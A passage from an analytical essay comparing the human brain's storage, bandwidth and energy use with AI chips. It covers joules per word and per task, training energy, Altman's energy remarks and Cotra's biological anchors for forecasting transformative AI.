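Hinton is plainly right about facts that people can write down, which counts against the view that a machine needs a parameter for every synapse. But a chatbot has also read vastly more than any person could. Someone who lives to 80 has about 2.5 billion seconds to learn in and 10^14 synapses, or 40,000 synapses for every second of life. With so many connections and so little experience, a brain doesn't need to pack knowledge tightly, and may do better to use its spare connections to learn quickly from a few examples. A language model has far more data than it can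 store. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters that learned from 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could keep only 0.002 bits of each token, so it had to find general patterns that would save space. Hinton's comparison therefore shows that a great deal of knowledge fits into relatively few parameters, but not that a system with so few could learn a new job as fast as a person does.

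That same model is relevant to the lowest estimates of how much the brain stores. Its 8 billion parameters would hold 2.9 × 10^10 bits (3.6 gigabytes), almost exactly what Zheng and Meister think a person could take in over a century. It fits on the graphics card of a gaming PC, but it is nowhere near an AGI. Either it has stored the wrong information, as Byrnes would say, or a mind needs more memory than it takes to hold what it can be shown to remember.

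## Moving data between memory and processor

The strongest technical objection to the storage comparison is that a brain stores and processes information in the same place, while a chip has to fetch each parameter from memory before multiplying by it. Engineers call this problem the von Neumann bottleneck, a term the computer scientist John Backus first used in 1978, according to Riaz.

Three 20-terabyte disks could hold 59 terabytes, the lower estimate of the brain's storage based on counting synapses. Reading all of it once would take about 22 hours at 250 megabytes a second per disk. How much hardware a mind needs depends on how often the machine must read each piece of data, and estimates of this differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

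### From 740 chips to more than a million

On an online forum, a computer engineer who works on self-driving cars answered the claim that present machines are already powerful enough to match a brain. The engineer started from Reber's 2.5 petabytes and divided them among 86 trillion synapses, which gives 29 bytes each. That leaves room for the synapse's strength, for variables that change as it learns, and for an address recording which neurons it joins. The engineer then assumed that the computer must read all of this 1,000 times a second, because even a neuron that stays silent has to check whether it should fire. Nvidia's A100, a leading accelerator of 2020, reads 2 terabytes a second, so the sum is

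2.5 × 10^15 bytes × 1,000 per second = 2.5 × 10^18 bytes per second,

or 2.5 exabytes a second, which takes 1.25 million A100s. At 400 watts each, they would draw 500 megawatts. The engineer put the price at $249 billion, based on $199,000 per card. That was Nvidia's price for a server containing eight of them, so $31 billion would be nearer.

A machine sized by memory capacity instead would be far smaller. The 59 terabytes fit in about 740 H100s, each of which can read its whole memory 41 times a second. At 700 watts each, the H100s draw about 520 kilowatts, or 1.3 megawatts with the supporting equipment.

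The largest cause of the gap is the amount of data assumed per synapse. The forum estimate assumes 232 bits and the smaller estimate 4.7, a factor of 49. Another factor of 24 comes from reading everything 1,000 times a second instead of 41. Faster chips account for most of the rest.

The table shows these two assumptions separately, using H100s throughout. A machine needs enough chips to hold the data and enough to read it in time, so the number required is the larger of the two.

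| Data per synapse | When the machine reads a synapse | H100s to hold the data | H100s to read it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 bytes | 1,000 times a second | 31,000 | 760,000 |
| 29 bytes | Only when a spike arrives | 31,000 | 530 |
| 4.7 bits | 1,000 times a second | 740 | 18,000 |
| 4.7 bits | Only when a spike arrives | 740 | 13 |

In principle, the machine can skip silent synapses, and then only memory capacity is an obstacle, not reading speed. To decide whether a neuron fires, a program needs the neuron's current voltage, which it can store as a single number and keep updating. Reading and rewriting 86 billion four-byte voltages 1,000 times a second takes about 690 terabytes a second, a little over a quarter of the combined memory bandwidth of 740 H100s. If a variable only fades after each spike, the program can leave it alone until the next spike and then calculate the total decay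 in one step.

But a working copy needs more than 4.7 bits per synapse, because those bits store only the synapse's strength. Adding a 36-bit address for each synapse's target neuron raises the total to about 510 terabytes, which would take 6,400 H100s drawing 4.5 megawatts to hold. A program could shorten the addresses wherever the wiring follows a rule, so a few thousand chips seems a fairer estimate for a synapse-by-synapse copy than either 740 or a million.

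Fewer of the newer chips would be needed. NVIDIA lists its Rubin accelerator with 288 gigabytes of memory, readable at 19.2 terabytes a second. About 205 Rubins, filling less than three racks, would hold 59 terabytes, and each could read its whole memory 67 times a second. A 100-megawatt data centre runs 40,000 of them, or 2.5 kilowatts each including supporting equipment, so 205 would use about half a megawatt. The H100 figure of 520 kilowatts is about the same only because it excludes supporting equipment. If the copy included addresses, it would need about 1,800 Rubins and 4.4 megawatts.

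The chips would also have to exchange data on which neurons had fired. At 0.7 spikes per neuron per second, a brain produces 60 billion spikes a second, and identifying the neuron that fired each one takes 270 gigabytes a second. The outside connections of one Rubin rack carry 32.4 terabytes a second, counting both directions, so the volume is manageable. But delivering billions of tiny messages to scattered places is much harder than sending one long block of data, and bandwidth figures don't reflect that difficulty.

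### Why a thousand GPUs might run a thousand minds

Jacob Cannell's estimate that 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 AGIs follows from an imbalance between arithmetic and memory. He estimates that a 2021 GPU can do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but has less than a thousandth of the memory the network needs. Running one such mind would therefore take about 1,000 GPUs, which together can do enough arithmetic for about 1,000 minds.

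The spare arithmetic capacity can run about 1,000 copies of the mind in parallel on one shared set of parameters, using about a kilowatt per copy. It can't make one copy run 1,000 times faster, because the chips would have to read all their parameters 1,000 times as often.

Cannell's figures for wiring show how much energy the sharing saves. On a large GPU, a bit travels about 3 centimetres from the memory to the processor. Moving the 10^15 bits of a brain-sized network that far takes about 3 kilojoules, so doing it 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts. Divided among 1,000 copies, that is 300 watts each, but a mind running alone would need the full 300 kilowatts. A brain avoids this energy use because only the neurons' signals travel long distances, and there are about 10,000 times fewer of these signals than synapses.

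The saving lasts only while the copies share one set of parameters, so Cannell's machine suits 1,000 copies that pool what they learn. If each copy kept its own changes from its own experience, the chips would have to store and fetch each copy's parameters separately.

#### Dense arithmetic and a sparse brain

Byrnes claimed that one gaming PC would be enough. Cannell objected that GPUs reach their rated speed only on dense arithmetic, where they multiply full tables of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse. Within a patch of cortex, at most about one in ten of the possible connections exists, so a table with room for all of them has 10^15 entries, most of them zero. Processing the whole table 100 times a second takes 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times what Byrnes had allowed.

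Running a single mind also means processing only one input at a time, so memory bandwidth sets the limit, and Cannell based his estimate of 100 RTX 4090s on that limit. But 100 of those cards have only 2.4 terabytes of memory in total, and storing 10^14 synapses at one byte each would take more than 4,000 cards.

The point about sparseness also counts against Cannell's own estimate. If one mind takes 10^17 FLOP/s, then 1,000 GPUs at 10^15 FLOP/s can run only ten copies, and each copy draws 100 kilowatts instead of 1 kilowatt. Getting back to 1,000 copies requires software or chips that skip the zeros. Current accelerators skip some of them, but the gain is small so far. At 4 bits, NVIDIA rates Rubin at 5 × 10^16 operations a second for inference with zeros skipped, and at 3.5 × 10^16 for training without skipping them.

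In reply, Byrnes doubted that the brain uses so many synapses to save computation. If it did, it should need fewer operations per thought than a compact language model. He guessed that a tenth of the cortex does work like GPT-3's and that one thought takes 0.3 seconds. If the whole cortex performs 10^14 FLOP/s, a thought would then take 3 × 10^12 operations, ten times the roughly 3 × 10^11 needed for one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3.

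Cannell redid the calculation with a lower figure for the brain and a higher one for GPT-3. He got 3 × 10^11 operations for the brain and 8 × 10^11 for GPT-3, which he considered equal given the uncertainty. Both versions assume that a pass through GPT-3 is roughly equivalent to a human thought, and nobody knows how to check that. They also count only operations, but Cannell's main complaint was about memory. When GPT-3 runs for a single user, the processor spends most of its time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory.

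Byrnes guessed in 2024 that the unlikely hypotheses a good learner tracks matter for fewer than 1% of the spikes that cross synapses. For the rest, a machine could consult a much smaller, compressed store of its current beliefs. If memory proved to be a bottleneck, he expected researchers to have plenty of ways around it.

Some current language models already work a little like this. In a "mixture of experts", a small network selects which parts of the model handle each token, and the chip reads only those parts. Olin-Ammentorp notes that several leading models use this method. It reduces how much data the chip must read but not how much memory the model takes up, so it helps Byrnes's case only if all of an AGI's knowledge still fits in storage that the PC can read quickly.

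### Batching and the robot that thinks alone

The sharing that makes Cannell's 1,000 copies affordable is a form of batching. Olin-Ammentorp describes its effect on energy with a simple formula. If a chip handles b requests together, the energy per token is approximately

E(b) ≈ (m × b + k) / b = m + k/b,

where k is the energy spent on loading the model's parameters, which is the same however many requests share them, and m is the additional energy for each request.

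A model with 20 billion 16-bit parameters would fill half of an H100's memory. Reading them takes 12 milliseconds, during which the chip uses about 8 joules at full power. Here k is 8 joules, and m is assumed to be 0.1 for illustration. If the chip draws 700 watts throughout, the formula also gives the time each user waits between tokens.

| Requests in the batch | Energy per token | Wait between one user's tokens |
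|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 J | 12 ms |
| 8 | 1.1 J | 13 ms |
| 80 | 0.2 J | 23 ms |
| 800 | 0.11 J | 126 ms |

Processing 80 requests together instead of one at a time cuts the energy per token by a factor of 40 and doubles the wait. Increasing the batch from 80 to 800 saves less than a tenth of a joule more per token and makes every user wait five times as long. Olin-Ammentorp reports the same pattern in benchmarks of 12 language models on Nvidia chips, though the best batch size differs from model to model.

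A robot that runs its own model can't collect a batch this way, because it has only one body and what it sees next depends on what it has just done. If it makes ten decisions a second, waiting for 80 of them would take eight seconds, and it might hit something in that time. It therefore uses the full 8.1 joules for each token. At ten tokens a second, that is 81 watts, compared with 2 watts for the same service from a shared machine.

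Three methods could partly solve this problem. A robot could send its questions to a data centre, where a chip would process them in a batch with those of other robots, but it would then depend on a fast and reliable connection. It could also use a batch to examine many possible plans at once, if it has a use for that many. A mixture of experts helps a lone robot more than it helps a busy data centre. If each token needs only a twentieth of the parameters, k falls from 8 joules to 0.4 and the robot uses half a joule per token. In a large batch, different requests use different experts, so the chip still reads most of the model.

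The brain can handle looking, listening, planning and walking at the same time. It does so without batching, with little delay and on a constant 20 watts, although a person cannot hold 80 separate conversations at once. Olin-Ammentorp thinks the brain still has a clear lead over chips in this kind of multitasking.

### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

Traversed edges per second (TEPS), the unit that AI Impacts applied to the brain, comes from a test in which a computer builds and searches a huge random network of points and links (edges). The computer starts from a randomly chosen point and follows links outwards until it has found every point it can reach, then repeats this from up to 64 starting points. Since each link may lead anywhere in memory, or to another processor, it is hard to read the data in long blocks, and the score depends mainly on how fast the machine can move small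 pieces of data.

In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, Grace (2015) suspected that communication limits the brain because it tends to limit large computers. AI Impacts estimated the brain's performance at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS), assuming 0.1 to 2 spikes a second at each synapse. The best machine at the time, the Sequoia supercomputer, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, just above the bottom of that range.

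Supercomputers are now well within the range estimated for the brain. Japan's Fugaku reached 2.04 × 10^14 TEPS, according to Graph500, which ranks machines on the test. A cluster of 8,192 H100s in Dallas reached 4.1 × 10^14 in November 2025, according to NVIDIA. That is 23 times the low estimate for the brain and about two thirds of the high one.

The cost of a brain's worth of communication has fallen much more slowly than AI Impacts expected. It guessed that its 2015 price of $4,700 to $170,000 an hour would fall tenfold every four years. By Epoch AI's data-centre cost figures, the Dallas cluster costs roughly $14,000 an hour to run. Scaling this to AI Impacts' range of estimates for the brain gives about $600 to $22,000 an hour, an eightfold fall in a decade. By this measure, matching the brain's communication still costs far more than a typical worker, though chips newer than the H100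 would probably lower the cost.

The test is easier than simulating a brain in some ways and harder in others. The network in Dallas had 35 trillion links, between a ninth and a fifth of AI Impacts' estimate of the number of synapses in the brain. A fast search program can also skip links to points it has already found and still have them counted in its score, but a brain simulation can't skip spikes this way. But many of the brain's connections are short, whereas random links are about the hardest kind to follow. AI Impacts also assumed that following one link does the job of one spike, which is wrong if the exact timing of a spike carries much information.

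The brain's lead is much clearer in energy efficiency. On 20 watts, it achieves between 9 × 10^11 and 3.2 × 10^13 TEPS per watt. The Dallas cluster achieves about 7 × 10^7, counting only its chips' power, so the brain is at least 12,000 times as efficient. Small machines are far more efficient than the cluster. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025) ranks computers by efficiency on small networks, and the leader, a single-node machine at Hunan University in China, reaches 2.2 × 10^10 TEPS per watt. That is 300 times the cluster's figure, and the low estimate for the brain is only 40 times higher. But the machine's network had 67 million points and about a billion links, a tiny fraction of a brain's. The large cluster presumably uses much of its energy to reach distant data.

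### Chips that compute in or near their memory

The obvious remedy is to build chips more like the brain, with memory and arithmetic in one place. The simplest version puts a lot of fast memory beside the arithmetic units, so the parameters stay put and only the intermediate results move between parts of the chip.

This fast memory, called SRAM, needs six transistors per bit, so it takes up a lot of space, and it has barely shrunk in recent chip generations. An H100 has 50 megabytes of it in its main cache, compared with 80 gigabytes of slower memory alongside the processor. Even a chip the size of a silicon wafer holds only about 100 gigabytes, according to Olin-Ammentorp, so 59 terabytes would take about 590 wafers.

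The approach is still worthwhile for language models, which are much smaller than that. Nvidia now sells racks of such chips, based on designs by the company Groq, to work alongside its Rubin GPUs. Nvidia projects that the combination will deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt on models with trillions of parameters.

A more radical design does the arithmetic inside the memory. It uses a grid of wires with a small electrical component at each crossing, whose resistance represents one parameter. Voltages representing the inputs are applied to the rows, and the current through each crossing is proportional to the voltage and how easily the component conducts. The currents in each column add up automatically. The grid therefore multiplies a whole table of parameters by a set of inputs in one step, without moving any parameters.

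Engineers have built such components with many distinct levels, with long lifetimes, and in large numbers, but combining all three in one commercial product has proved difficult. The grid also works with continuous voltages and currents, while the rest of the computer works with digital numbers, and converting between the two can use up most of the energy the grid saves. Ordinary chips now use less energy because they have moved to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which leaves less for the grid to save. Olin-Ammentorp thinks analog designs can succeed only if they avoid most of these conversions or greatly reduce the energy each one uses, for instance by representing a number as the timing of a pulse instead of its height.

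Flash memory, the kind used in phones and solid-state drives, may be a better place to store a brain's worth of parameters. Manufacturers keep making it denser by stacking more layers. At the density that Wright and colleagues assume, 59 terabytes would cover about 150 square centimetres, the size of a postcard. Experimental accelerators already do some of their arithmetic in flash. However, a flash cell typically wears out after a few thousand rewrites, so a parameter that changed every second would ruin its cell within hours. Olin-Ammentorp suggests keeping slowly changing knowledge of the world in flash and recent experience in memory that tolerates constant rewriting.

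Other brain-inspired chips save energy by working only when something happens, much as a neuron uses little energy on a synapse until a spike arrives. Event cameras apply the same idea to vision. Each pixel sends data only when its brightness changes, so the camera doesn't have to send a full picture dozens of times a second. Operators have already used these cameras in space to track debris, and the Australian company BrainChip sells a low-power processor for cameras and sensors. Riaz expects brain-inspired chips to work alongside GPUs instead of replacing them, because GPUs remain exceptionally good at the dense arithmetic in today's AI models. For now, the models closest to general intelligence run on the hardware least like the brain, while the most brain-like chips run small tasks on batteries.

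## Energy per task and energy spent on learning

Comparing the power used by the brain and AI hardware ignores how much work each does. Energy per task is a fairer measure, and language models now do enough of the desk work people do for researchers to compare the two directly.

### Joules per word

Olin-Ammentorp chose conversation as the unit of work. At 20 watts and a median rate of 200 words a minute, the brain uses

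20 joules per second × 60 seconds ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word.

Most people speak between 100 and 300 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses between 12 joules per word for slow talkers and 4 for fast ones. He took the energy per token of 12 language models, running on Nvidia H100 or B200 chips, from ML.ENERGY, a public benchmark that runs models under realistic loads, and multiplied it by two tokens per word. The models used clearly less than 6 joules per word. In a statistical test, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was below one in a thousand. However, he calculated the human figures by dividing a fixed 20 watts by speaking rates from an assumed bell curve, so the test can't detect an error in those assumptions.

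Two tokens per word is probably too many for English. Epoch AI uses 0.75 words per token for OpenAI's models, or 1.33 tokens per word, which would cut the machines' energy per word by a third. Counting the energy used outside the GPUs would raise it again, because ML.ENERGY records only what the GPUs use. Accelerators account for 58% of the energy in Google's own measurements, and *Where Does the Energy Go?*, a 2026 study of AI agents on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, found almost the same share within a single system.

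The table applies both corrections to four ML.ENERGY results. The energy figures and answer lengths come from *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers.

| Model | Joules per token, GPUs only | Joules per word, Olin-Ammentorp's method | Joules per word, both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
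| Mixtral 8x22B | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 2.1 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.5 |

The corrections nearly cancel, and all four models stay below 6 joules per word. The smallest Llama uses less than a sixth of the brain's energy per word, but DeepSeek-R1 uses only slightly less than the brain. DeepSeek-R1's figure also counts every token of hidden reasoning as part of the text produced for the reader. Smaller models use less energy partly because they are less capable, and joules per word does not measure whether the answers are correct.

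Writing takes more brain energy per word than conversation because it is slower. Someone who drafts 500 words in an hour uses 144 joules of brain energy per word, 24 times the figure for conversation. Melbourne Business School's *AI agents are scaling fast and so is their energy footprint* cites a 2024 study in which AI emitted up to 1,500 times less carbon dioxide per page than human writers. The ratio is so large that the study presumably counted far more than brain energy in the writers' emissions.

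The figure of 6 joules per word is based on the whole brain's power. Concentrated thought adds only a watt or so, and counting just that extra power gives 0.3 joules per word, less than any model in the table uses. If the body's full 100 watts are counted, the figure rises to 30 joules, and every model uses far less.

The machines also lose most of their advantage when they serve one person at a time, because they can't spread the energy of reading their parameters across many users. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, calculated the energy use from Apple's measurements of a desktop computer running a model with 27 billion parameters. The computer drew about 300 watts at its peak and produced 19.7 tokens a second, so it used at most 15 joules per token. That is 20 joules per word, more than three times the brain's figure. Storing the parameters at 4 bits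 instead of 16 should cut this to between 5 and 7 joules, roughly level with the brain.

### A chatbot answer in seconds of brain time

Most published figures for AI are per question, and the most thorough comes from Google. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the electricity used by the machines that run the Gemini chatbot. They also counted cooling, other overheads and the idle machines that Google keeps ready for busy periods. The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (864 joules), which a brain uses in 43 seconds. Counting only the active accelerators in Google's more efficient data centres would have given 0.10 watt-hours, or 18 seconds of brain activity. Neither figure includes training, outside networks or the user's own device.

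A person could speak about 140 words in 43 seconds, so the machine uses less energy per word if its typical answer is longer than that. Google didn't publish the length. Its median is also one model's average energy per prompt, rather than the energy of the middle prompt itself. According to Google's description, quoted in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026), the method averages the energy per prompt for each model, ranks the models by that average, and picks the one that serves the middle prompt.

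Epoch AI had to estimate ChatGPT's energy use without inside data. It assumed that the GPT-4o model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and gives a 500-token answer, which takes 10^14 operations. An H100 at full speed would need a tenth of a second for this, but Epoch AI assumed that chips reach only 10% of their full speed when answering questions, so the answer takes one second. At 1,050 watts, including the server and the building, that comes to about 0.3 watt-hours, which a brain would use in 54 seconds. The answer is about 400 words long, so each word takes just under 3 joules, less than half of what the brain uses per word in conversation or when reading at 200 words a minute.

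OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given a similar figure of 0.34 watt-hours, without explaining how OpenAI calculated it. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, includes 33 for a short chat answer. The highest, about 3 watt-hours, is 100 times the lowest, but it dates from 2023 and assumes older chips and much longer answers. Five estimates for the standard versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, or for similar large services, fall between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 43 to 76 seconds. Their agreement is encouraging, though only Google's figure is a documented measurement.

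The comparison can also change quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold in one year. The median prompt a year earlier therefore used about 8 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 24 minutes.

### Long reasoning and agents

A short chat answer is now one of the least demanding tasks people give a language model. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer. Agents take many steps to complete a task, running programs and reading files, and each step is a new request to the model. The table converts Bahi's reference values into brain time, with the range of the underlying estimates in brackets.

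| Task | Watt-hours | Time in which a brain uses as much |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 (0.16–0.99) | 1 minute |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 (2.5–6.0) | 9 minutes |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 (1.1–34) | 14 minutes |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 (60–290) | 7.5 hours |
| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 (1,200–5,900) | 4.5 days |

The estimate for reasoning comes almost entirely from one modelling study. Oviedo and colleagues simulated a busy data centre and got a similar figure, 3.9 watt-hours for a median answer of 5,000 tokens.

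The figures for agents come from only two people's logs. Couch, who works in software, counted the tokens in his sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. His median session used 592,000 tokens, which he converted to 41 watt-hours. He guessed the energy per token from Epoch AI's estimate for very long inputs and Anthropic's prices for different kinds of token. As a check, he multiplied his energy use by the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to his own spending. This gave 85 megawatts for all the company's inference, close to an outside estimate of at least 80.

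The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather describes heavier use of agents in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (August 2026). Over eight weeks, he typed 1,138 prompts, which led to 14,000 requests to the model and used about 170 kilowatt-hours, or 150 watt-hours per prompt. The true total could be half or twice as much. Averaged over day and night, his agents drew about 125 watts, as much as six brains.

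Only 0.4% of the tokens were text or code that the model wrote. Another 96% were earlier material that it reread at each step. Dividing all the energy among the words produced gives about 60 joules per word, ten times the brain's figure for conversation. An agent therefore uses less energy than a brain only if it replaces enough human time. At 150 watt-hours, it breaks even if it replaces 7.5 hours of a programmer's time, counting only the brain's energy, or 1.5 hours, counting the whole body's. Neither Couch nor Hausfather recorded how long the same work would have taken by hand, so it is unclear from their logs whether the agents used less energy than a person would have.

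Energy use has been measured directly for smaller systems. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured a model that, with its reasoning switched on, used 313 kilojoules per problem on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. Contestants get 12 minutes per problem, and a brain uses 14 kilojoules in that time, so the model used about 22 times as much. Its energy use per token was high, at 30 joules, probably because the system was handling few requests at once. At the energy per token of DeepSeek-R1 on a busy machine, including the rest of the data centre, the same 10,500 tokens would take about 43 kilojoules, three times what the brain uses.

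*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports the energy used by 832 agent runs on a single local device. The median run used between 63 and 354 kilojoules, depending on the kind of task, which is as much as a brain uses in 52 minutes to 5 hours. On average, a failed run used 0.94 to 2.9 times as much energy as a successful one, depending on the test. Failures can therefore account for most of the energy used per solved problem. If an agent succeeds once in ten attempts and each failure uses 2.9 times as much energy as a success, each solved problem takes 27 times as much energy as the successful run alone.

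### From cheap answers to sufficient hardware

Low energy per answer is good evidence that present chips can do some mental work for a reasonable amount of power. It also leaves room for harder tasks to use much more energy. An agent's task takes about 440 times as much energy as a short chat answer. Suppose a day of an AGI's work took 440 times as much energy as the agent's task, or 66 kilowatt-hours. The electricity would cost about $6.40 at the American industrial price, and the full cost of the data centre, on Epoch AI's figures, would be about $64, compared with the median American worker's earnings of about $246 a day.

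The figure of 440 is only an illustration, since no energy figures exist for tasks that machines can't yet do. If the missing abilities need better algorithms, they might take hardly any more energy. If they need a far larger model or millions of failed attempts, they could take too much energy to be practical, even though chat uses little.

A model that uses little energy per answer may also still need a large machine. Epoch AI's figure of 0.3 watt-hours corresponds to one second of computing on a single H100, but it assumes that GPT-4o has 400 billion parameters in total. At 8 bits each, these would fill the memory of five H100s, which draw almost 9 kilowatts with their supporting equipment. Each answer uses little energy because many users share those chips, so the figure is poor evidence that one affordable machine could run one mind.

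### Twenty years of food

The energy figures so far leave out learning. In 20 years, a 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours and a 100-watt body about 17.5. The figure for the body is somewhat too high, because small children use less energy than adults.

Training a leading AI model takes far more energy. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 310 gigawatt-hours to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Epoch based this on 246 million hours of H100 time and allowed for other equipment, cooling and chips seldom drawing their full rated power. The number of hours is uncertain because it relies on vague public statements by xAI. Newer models may well have needed more, since the power required to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year, according to Ostrovsky.

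How many upbringings this equals depends on which energy uses we count as part of raising a child. Total US energy consumption, including transport, heating and industry, averages 9.2 kilowatts per person.

| Energy charged to one person | Over 20 years | People raised on the energy of Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, 20 W | 3.5 MWh | 88,000 |
| Body, 100 W | 17.5 MWh | 18,000 |
| Share of American energy use, 9.2 kW | 1,600 MWh | 190 |

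The last row slightly overstates the person's energy use relative to Grok's, because the national figure counts fuel while Grok's counts electricity, and power stations lose much of the energy in their fuel. Even so, one training run used as much energy as a village of Americans uses while growing up.

The energy needed to train a small model is much closer to what one person's body uses over a life. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that a human body uses about 22 megawatt-hours in 25 years, the same as training a model with 10 billion parameters. The training energy depends on how much text the model learns from. At the speed per chip that Meta reported for Llama 4, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 900 megawatt-hours, or 41 times what the body uses in those 25 years. In either case, the model has read far more than the person, but the person can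 also walk, cook and look after a child.

### Altman's argument

On 20 February 2026, an interviewer in New Delhi asked Altman about AI's energy use. He replied that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", counting 20 years of life and the food eaten in that time. He also counted the evolution of the hundred billion people who have ever lived, who learned to escape predators and worked out science. Many journalists reported the remarks, including Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*. Futurism quotes Altman as calling it "unfair" to compare the energy for training a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. He thinks the comparison should be between the energy each uses to answer a question once trained, and that AI has probably already caught up by that measure.

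Altman is right that a comparison should count training on both sides or on neither. His conclusion about answering questions also fits the evidence for short answers, where Google's and Epoch AI's figures are lower than the energy a brain would use to speak a reply of a few hundred words. Whether it holds for agents depends on how much human time they save. But his figures for upbringing and evolution don't show that training uses little energy. Twenty years of food contains a tiny fraction of the energy used to train Grok 4, so the comparison with upbringing doesn't favour the machine without some further reason.

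Including human evolution gives a much larger figure. If each of the hundred billion people lived for 20 years on 100 watts, their bodies used 1.75 million terawatt-hours, enough for more than five million training runs like Grok 4's. That history produced everyone now alive, although Altman attributed all of it to producing "you". Divided equally among eight billion people, the energy comes to about 220 megawatt-hours each. Even when this share is added to the energy used in a person's own upbringing, training Grok 4 took as much energy as producing about 1,300 people.

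If the ancestors' food counts towards a human's education, much of it should count towards a language model's too, because models learn from text that those people and their descendants wrote, including the science they had already worked out. People do inherit things from evolution that no model gets from text, such as a body and the instincts to run it. But engineers also make failed attempts, as evolution did. According to Ostrovsky, final training runs account for less than a quarter of the computing that OpenAI and two Chinese developers spend on research and development. If the same was true of xAI, developing Grok 4 took more than 1,200 gigawatt-hours.

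Another objection is that food keeps a person alive and doesn't only fuel learning. A child who never went to school would eat about as much, and a worker replaced by a machine still eats. A training run uses extra electricity that a company chose to use for that purpose. One can count a person's food when measuring how efficiently an organism learns, but society would not save that energy by building a model instead.

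Some critics rejected the comparison itself. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, wrote that he did not want to see technology equated with human beings, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026). This objection is to valuing people by what they produce, so measuring energy use cannot settle it.

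### One training run and many users

The best counterargument in AI's favor is that what a model learns can be copied. Every person has to learn to read from the beginning, but a company can train a model once and run as many copies as its chips can hold.

Epoch AI puts the power used to train models like GPT-4o at 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months, or roughly 49 gigawatt-hours in total. That is about 160 watt-hours for each of ChatGPT's 300 million users at the time, which a brain uses in eight hours. Those users sent a billion messages a day. If GPT-4o had answered all of them over the nine months it had then been available, training would add about 0.18 watt-hours to each message, less than the 0.3 watt-hours needed to produce the answer. Ostrovsky's more recent figure of 0.6 watt-hours for a message to a free chatbot includes a share of the energy for developing the model. A brain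 uses that much in under two minutes.

Training energy matters little to someone deciding whether to use a popular model, but it matters a lot to whoever has to build the data centre. The training energy per task also depends on how long the model stays in use. Companies often replace a leading model within a year or two, whereas a person can work for forty years after growing up and keep learning throughout.

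Copying helps less with what each copy needs to learn for itself. Olin-Ammentorp points out that the brain learns over seconds, nights of sleep, months and years, and changes only the regions that an experience involves. No method yet lets a large language model choose which of its own parameters to update, so developers usually adjust all of them, at great expense. A person who learns a new job in four weeks uses about 67 kilowatt-hours of bodily energy, most of which they would have used anyway to stay alive. Hausfather's agents used about 85 kilowatt-hours in an average four weeks, and nearly all the tokens they processed were material they had already read.

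## Whether hardware or software holds AI back, and what training adds

Machines that could run an AGI might still be unable to train one, so the optimists may be wrong that only the algorithm is missing. Training a language model with 100 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^25 operations. A single copy of the trained model writing ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people talk, would need 285,000 years to perform that many.

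A researcher would probably need large computers to discover the right learning algorithm, and would then still have to carry out the training it requires. Researchers can seldom tell from a description whether a learning algorithm works, so they try it, and some methods work well only at scale. In a 2022 guide to AI forecasting, Epoch AI notes that many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers had far more computing power. The main shortage in 1990 was hardware, though it would have been easy to conclude that the algorithm was missing. Even today, final training runs account for only a small part of the computing that developers use for research.

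### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She used estimates of the brain's computation to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the algorithms of 2020, and when a developer would be able to afford it. TAI here means a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so an AGI would presumably qualify.

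Her "lifetime anchor" treats the first 32 years of a person's life, about 10^9 seconds, as the brain's training run. With Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, the sum is

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

At the speed per chip that Meta reported for Llama 4, 1,000 H100s could do this in a month, for about $1.2 million at Epoch AI's data-centre costs. A single RTX 4090 would take 400 years, so Byrnes's guess that one gaming card will be enough for training can only be right if the figure for the brain is much lower.

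Cotra thought the raw lifetime figure was far too low, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. That much computation was also already affordable. If it were enough, a program on the scale of AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft, would have had a good chance of being transformative, and AlphaStar wasn't. After adjustments, her median for this anchor was 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI's guide gives 10^27 FLOP as the figure before those adjustments, a thousand times the result above. That would mean a brain performing 10^18 FLOP/s, unless the figure already includes an allowance for inefficient algorithms.

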